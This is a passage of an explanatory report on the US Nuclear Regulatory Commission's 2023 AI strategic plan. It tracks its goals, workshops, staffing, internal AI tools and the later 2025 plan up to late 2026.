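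This partly answers Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, who had asked whether using AI in design matters if engineers test the finished component. The regulators consider errors in such AI potentially serious, but they treat verifying its output as the safeguard.

AI can also affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which causes reactor shutdowns and puts unnecessary demands on the safety systems.

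The principles fall into five areas:

- **Existing engineering principles:** Designers should use the simplest suitable technology and avoid relying on any single layer of protection.
- **Human and organizational factors:** Operators may distrust AI or trust it too much, so designers should plan how people will notice a failure and take over.
- **Architecture:** Conventional systems can keep the AI's outputs within safe limits.
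- **Life cycle management:** Owners should watch for changes in data and performance, and remember that retraining can introduce new errors.
- **Documentation:** Developers should explain how the AI could fail and what would contain the consequences.

The regulators acknowledge that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, even though nuclear regulation often depends on such estimates for equipment. They also believe that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. The paper therefore emphasizes the systems around the AI. It is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country wouldn't bind the others.

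### Other partnerships and public workshops

Most of the other commitments under Goal 3 were to continue taking part in existing work, so they are easy to keep and hard to judge. The NRC planned to join International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) projects on AI's deployment at nuclear plants, its safety implications, and its relevance to severe accidents. In November 2026 the NRC reported continuing exchanges with the IAEA but no specific results. It was also working with French and German organizations on how regulators can use language software to analyse reports of plant events.

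The NRC already had agreements covering AI with the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an electricity industry research organization. The department funds Idaho National Laboratory's research on detecting equipment faults, which the laboratory presented to the NRC in May 2026. The department has also tested AI for writing licensing documents. ExecutiveGov reports that in one trial, software converted a reactor safety analysis into a 208-page draft of license application sections and identified missing information. The team now wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*.

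The agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* and its later announcements show six public meetings since the agency published its plan.

| Date | Event | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Workshop | Which characteristics of AI should affect regulation |
| 17 September 2024 | Workshop | Gap assessment and companies' uses of AI |
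| 13 March 2025 | Symposium | Updates from the NRC and industry |
| 24 September 2025 | Workshop | Response to the gap assessment, and the trial review |
| 12 March 2026 | Symposium | Draft report on the trial review, and practical uses |
| 15 September 2026 | Workshop | The NRC's own uses of AI, and progress on regulatory questions |

The NRC held the 2023 and 2024 workshops on the schedule set in the project plan. About 430 people from 12 countries attended in 2024, according to Lamb. Industry representatives there asked for "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses of AI together.

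### Has anyone asked the NRC to approve AI?

In 2023, the NRC expected that applications involving AI might arrive "in the next few years". Two years later, *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* (Hall and Bales, 2025) reported many uses of AI in activities the agency doesn't regulate and described regulated uses as "coming soon".

No public record found by December 2026 shows a company asking the NRC to approve AI in a regulated function, either in a licence application or in a topical report, though the record may be incomplete. A topical report seeks approval of a method that many applicants can then use. Dennis said in 2025 that sharing draft topical reports before an application had helped, but he didn't identify the companies or their proposals. He also cited earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a basis for reviewing modern AI.

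Companies can use AI in many ways without asking the NRC first. The NRC considers AI only when a company uses it in an activity the agency already has authority over. Hall and Bales's examples include sorting reports in a plant's corrective action program, examining materials for flaws, and using robots to help with inspections. At the symposium in March 2025, TerraPower described a document search tool, and Westinghouse presented software for arranging fuel in a reactor core.

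Some uses of AI come close to regulatory decisions. In September 2025 Bradley Fox of NuclearN.ai spoke about using AI for paperwork under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which sets out when a plant may make a change without prior approval. If a plant relied on such a tool and it made a mistake, the plant might make a change that the NRC should have reviewed first.

Condition monitoring seems a likely route to a first application. Software that warns engineers early can supplement the tests the NRC requires, but if a company wants it to replace one of those tests, the NRC has to decide whether it is good enough. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) records significant interest in using AI to analyse sensor data and diagnose the causes of alarms. TerraPower said at the meeting that it intends to use continuous monitoring to meet code requirements at the reactor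 it hopes to start in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 2030. It is unclear from the NRC's summary whether that monitoring will use AI.

The NRC's forecast had no end date, so the lack of a known application doesn't disprove it. NEI made a more testable prediction, that operating plants were unlikely to be ready to apply before the plan ends in September 2027. With ten months left, this still looks sound, though it doesn't cover new reactors such as TerraPower's.

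## What became of the goals for the NRC's own organization, staff and use of AI?

Under Goals 2, 4 and 5 of the 2023 plan, the NRC was to coordinate its offices, build its staff's skills, and try out AI to learn how to review it. By December 2026 the agency had set up committees and was using AI tools in its daily work. All three goals were meant to give the NRC more people who can evaluate a company's AI, but its public documents give little evidence that this has happened.

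| Task | Planned result | Known progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1: Steering committee | Charter by June 2023 | Done |
| 2.2: Community of practice | Charter by December 2023 | Launch expected in spring 2023, outcome unclear |
| 2.3: Database of AI projects | Created by December 2022, then quarterly updates | Created on time |
| 4.1: Skills survey and competency models | Survey by September 2024, models in use by December 2025 | Model developed by September 2024, no survey results found |
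| 4.2: Training | Updated training plan by March 2025, career opportunities in place by March 2027 | Some training held, no totals found |
| 4.3: Hiring and retention | Recruitment strategy by March 2026, retention plan by March 2027 | Hiring under way in 2024, no totals found |
| 5.1: Pilot studies with industry | Strategy by June 2025, studies until September 2027 | No pilot with a company found |
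| 5.2: Test environments and sandboxes | Work on sandboxes from July 2024 | Basic test environments by September 2025, no regulatory sandbox found |
| 5.3: Survey of methods for evaluating AI | Survey by March 2024, findings in use by March 2025 | No public record found |
| 5.4: Research | Funding plans by December 2023 and September 2024 | AI research under way in 2024 |

### Coordinating the offices

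The AI Steering Committee is a group of senior managers who guide spending on the plan's tasks and set up working groups. The NRC had already written the committee's charter when it issued the project plan. It had also built a database of its AI projects so that offices could see what others were doing and work together.

The community of practice was to be a network of staff from every program and regional office, who would share lessons from reviewing requests that involve AI. Ian Davis of X-energy asked in 2022 whether outsiders could join, and the NRC then clarified in the plan that both the network and the committee were internal. Staff also had until December 2023 to decide whether the agency needed a center of expertise, a group of specialists to support AI reviews, but it is unclear what they decided.

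The NRC set up more committees as it prepared to use AI itself. In September 2024 it issued an AI compliance plan, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required of federal agencies. The plan describes an AI Governance Board of senior officials, who consider which AI tools the agency may use and how to manage the risks. An AI Strategic Leadership Council, led jointly by the information technology and research offices, assesses what staff and other resources the agency needs. The plan applies only to the NRC's own systems and excludes "non-agency uses of AI".

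### Building a skilled staff

For Goal 4, the NRC wanted "the right number of people with the right skills at the right time". Staff would first survey existing skills and then write competency models, which list the skills each role needs. They would also check whether inspectors and risk analysts should have to learn about AI to qualify for their jobs.

The NRC expected recruitment to be difficult because it might not be well known among AI specialists. Its hiring forecasts also depended on Task 1.4, which has no public results. NEI's James Slider asked in 2022 which disciplines besides AI the reviewers would need. The NRC agreed that reviewers would need a range of expertise but had not worked out which kinds.

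According to the compliance plan, the NRC had a competency model by September 2024, three months before a draft was due. It was using a faster federal hiring process and had obtained extra AI positions in the fiscal year 2025 budget. It also held informal training sessions and prepared a course on the capabilities and risks of generative AI. The agency reported that staff were interested in AI but that some were nervous about it and many knew little about it.

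The compliance plan lists the skills the agency was looking for, but not how many people it hired or trained. The skills were business analysis, using AI to find information and generate content, and testing, developing and monitoring AI applications. Someone who can test and monitor AI could help assess a company's model. The other skills are mainly useful for running the NRC's own tools.

The NRC also had to plan for a smaller workforce. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), an annual review by the NRC's independent auditor, the Office of the Inspector General, reports that a May 2025 executive order required the agency to reduce staffing, although some functions, such as licensing new reactors, could grow. In December 2025 the NRC was drafting an AI Action Plan with a section on cultivating "an AI-proficient workforce". That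 section is about adopting AI, whereas the same phrase in the title of Goal 4 in 2023 referred to people who could review the industry's AI.

### What Goal 5 meant in 2023

Under Goal 5, NRC staff would develop use cases with different kinds of data to learn how people test AI models and check claims about them.

Several commenters hoped for AI tools that the NRC could put to work. Rob De La Espriella, the former inspector, wanted algorithms that could search "mountains of reports and documents" for signs that a plant's performance was declining. DataRobot advised on where to host models and how to monitor them. The NRC replied that the plan focused on the industry's AI and that deploying the agency's own applications was not its goal. It told Gunnison Consulting Group that the use cases were for research and "not for operation or deployment".

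The NRC left its own use of AI to Appendix B, "Using Artificial Intelligence Tools to Enhance NRC Activities", which it described as an acknowledgment that there could be internal uses. The appendix also discusses which of the NRC's data would be most useful for AI and other advanced tools that support its decisions. This question comes from the agency's evidence-building plan, which federal law requires.

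The separation was not complete, because the NRC also wrote in Goal 5 that it expected "internal uses of AI tools" to prepare staff for reviews, especially if companies used the same tools. The agency's later adoption of AI could therefore contribute to Goal 5, even though the goal didn't call for it.

The NRC planned to run pilot studies with companies from July 2025 to September 2027 and to start recording the lessons in October 2026. The closest known exercise to such a study is the trial review, but its mock submission came from a national laboratory, not a company.

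**Sandboxes.** The NRC defines a regulatory sandbox as an isolated environment where innovators can develop and test products to inform regulatory decisions. The task provides sandboxes for NRC staff, not the shared ones that industry representatives requested in 2024. In September 2025, Flanders reported in *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* ("the 2025 plan") that the NRC had basic environments for developing and testing AI but no dedicated funding for AI research and development. He was describing support for the agency's own tools, so this doesn't show that reviewers have a sandbox for testing a company's model.

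**Survey of evaluation methods.** Staff had until March 2024 to study how industry and other regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, evaluate AI. The gap assessment published in October 2024 still recommended a review of other agencies' work, which suggests the survey was unfinished or insufficient.

The NRC also funds university research. In 2022 it awarded 20 grants worth about $10 million in total, three of them for projects that included machine learning or other data science. It warned that academic proposals on AI might have limited relevance to regulation and planned to tell universities more about what it needed.

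### From research to daily use

In October 2023, five months after the plan came out, NRC Chair Christopher Hanson asked staff how AI could improve the agency's own work. Furstenau (2024), in *Advancing the Use of Artificial Intelligence at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported the results. The agency's 23 offices and regions proposed 61 uses, and specialists sorted them:

- **Generative AI (16):** for example, summarizing meetings and documents
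- **Other AI (20):** for example, analysing public comments on proposed rules or helping to schedule inspectors
- **No AI needed (25):** ordinary data analysis or automation would be enough

The agency had already used computer vision to digitize 1.3 million records from 1979 to 1999 and added AI to the staff's search engine for ADAMS, its document library. For fiscal year 2025, Furstenau planned to invest in generative AI that worked with existing software and in further AI features for searching ADAMS. He expected about a third of the proposed uses to be based on these two tools.

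NRC lawyers found no significant legal concerns but said that some uses of AI, including in investigations, enforcement and emergency communication, would have to wait for an agency-wide strategy and governance rules. They wanted the rules to address the risk that staff would base decisions on incorrect or misleading data.

Furstenau, who led the research office when it wrote the 2023 plan, argued that using AI would help staff understand it and so regulate it better. This is plausible when the NRC and companies use similar tools. An employee who has seen a language model invent a reference will know to check for the same mistake in a company's documents. But staff learn much less from using a language model about how to review a neural network that predicts fuel temperature, where they have to judge the training data and the effects of faulty sensors.

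In its compliance plan, the NRC said it intended to buy commercial AI and had no plans to write its own. Buying is probably cheaper and easier for a small agency, but it gives staff less of the practice in training and testing models that they would need to question a developer closely.

The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, a public inventory, had four entries in January 2026:

| Tool | Use | Status |
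|---|---|---|
| SimplifAI | Finding and generating text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work | Deployed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Routine administrative tasks and communication | Deployed |
| USAi | Secure access to several language models | Not yet deployed |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government | Testing what leading models can do | Not yet deployed |

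One tool can serve many of the 61 proposed uses, so the inventory's four entries don't show how many proposals the agency adopted. The inventory also leaves out research and sensitive uses. It gives no figures for the number of users, the accuracy of the tools or the time they save.

The NRC hopes that SimplifAI will preserve knowledge that the agency would otherwise lose when experienced staff leave. The agency says AI supports professional judgment and does not replace it. De La Espriella's concern about over-reliance on AI has become more practical now that a deployed tool supports licensing and oversight. The NRC issued rules of behavior for generative AI in May 2025, according to its Office of the Inspector General.

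### The 2025 plan

The NRC (2025) released the 2025 plan on 29 September 2025 under Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The plan also responds to an OMB memorandum on speeding up the federal government's use of AI. Scott Flanders, who was both chief information officer and chief AI officer, prepared and issued it. He set three goals:

1. **Productivity:** adopt AI where it helps the agency's mission and makes staff more efficient.
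2. **Staff adoption:** train and support staff so that they can use AI confidently and responsibly.
3. **A sustainable AI ecosystem:** provide the infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and long-term skills that AI needs.

The goals overlap. One objective, about infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and skills, appears word for word under both the first and the third.

Flanders named several uses, some being introduced and others in development. Generative AI would help staff review applications for licence renewals and power uprates, which raise the maximum power at which a reactor is licensed to run. It would also help with environmental reviews, new rules, preparation for inspections, and reviews of advanced reactors that repeat an earlier design. More routine uses included drafting documents, prioritizing email and summarizing congressional hearings. An NRC employee spoke about AI for power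 uprate reviews at the agency's workshop that month.

Both plans deal with AI and licence reviews, but they cover different things. If a company applied to renew a reactor's licence and proposed using AI to monitor ageing pipes, the 2025 plan would cover software that helps NRC staff find relevant passages in the application, while the 2023 plan would cover whether those staff can judge the company's monitoring software.

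| | 2023 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Five members of the research office | Chief AI officer |
| Reason | Industry interest in AI | Executive order and OMB memorandum |
| Main purpose | Prepare staff to review companies' AI | Help staff use AI in their own work |
| Goals | Regulatory readiness, organization, partnerships, workforce, use cases | Productivity, staff adoption, AI ecosystem |
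| Role of use cases | Research that teaches staff how to review AI | Practical help with the agency's work |
| Goal for reviewing companies' AI | Yes, the highest priority | None |

The 2025 plan promises performance measures for each goal but sets none. It lists seven areas for them, including productivity, workforce and public confidence, but gives no targets or dates. The plan is about efficiency, but faster reviews are an improvement only if staff still catch the same problems, so useful measures would track errors as well as time saved.

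### Does the 2025 plan replace the 2023 plan?

In one document, from December 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General wrote that the new plan "replaced the previous AI Strategic Plan from 2023". The office gave no further explanation and cited no decision to withdraw the earlier plan.

Neither the 2025 plan nor the NRC's announcement of it mentions the 2023 plan, so neither says that the new plan replaces the old one. The 2024 staff paper suggests that it does not. In that paper, Furstenau proposed an "enterprisewide" strategy for the agency's own use of AI that would "complement" the 2023 plan. The 2025 plan appears to be that strategy, since the NRC announced it under the title "NRC's Enterprisewide Strategy on AI".

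The agency also continued the work that the 2023 plan began. For example, staff presented a draft report on the trial review in March 2026. The inspector general's report says that the NRC must be ready to review licensees' proposed uses of AI in good time. The 2025 plan doesn't provide for that work, though it may now be the NRC's current "AI Strategic Plan" in name.

### A combined committee and a new name

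By October 2026 the NRC had created an integrated AI and Data Steering Committee. Its stated purpose, to prepare the agency for the future use of AI in NRC-regulated activities, is worded almost the same as that of the 2023 committee. This part of Goal 2 therefore remains in place, at least formally.

The 2023 plan is harder to find. An earlier version of the NRC's main AI page introduced it as "The NRC's AI Strategic Plan". The current page, the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that name for the 2025 plan and doesn't list the 2023 plan. Besides the 2025 plan, the only accomplishments it lists are the new committee and the workshop of September 2026.

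The page's title comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Under the order, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI" in its communications. The main page's title changed between 29 October and 4 November. People often use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, but the NRC uses the new term for the same technologies as before. The committee and the 2025 plan still have "AI" in their names, so anyone searching the agency's records will need both terms.
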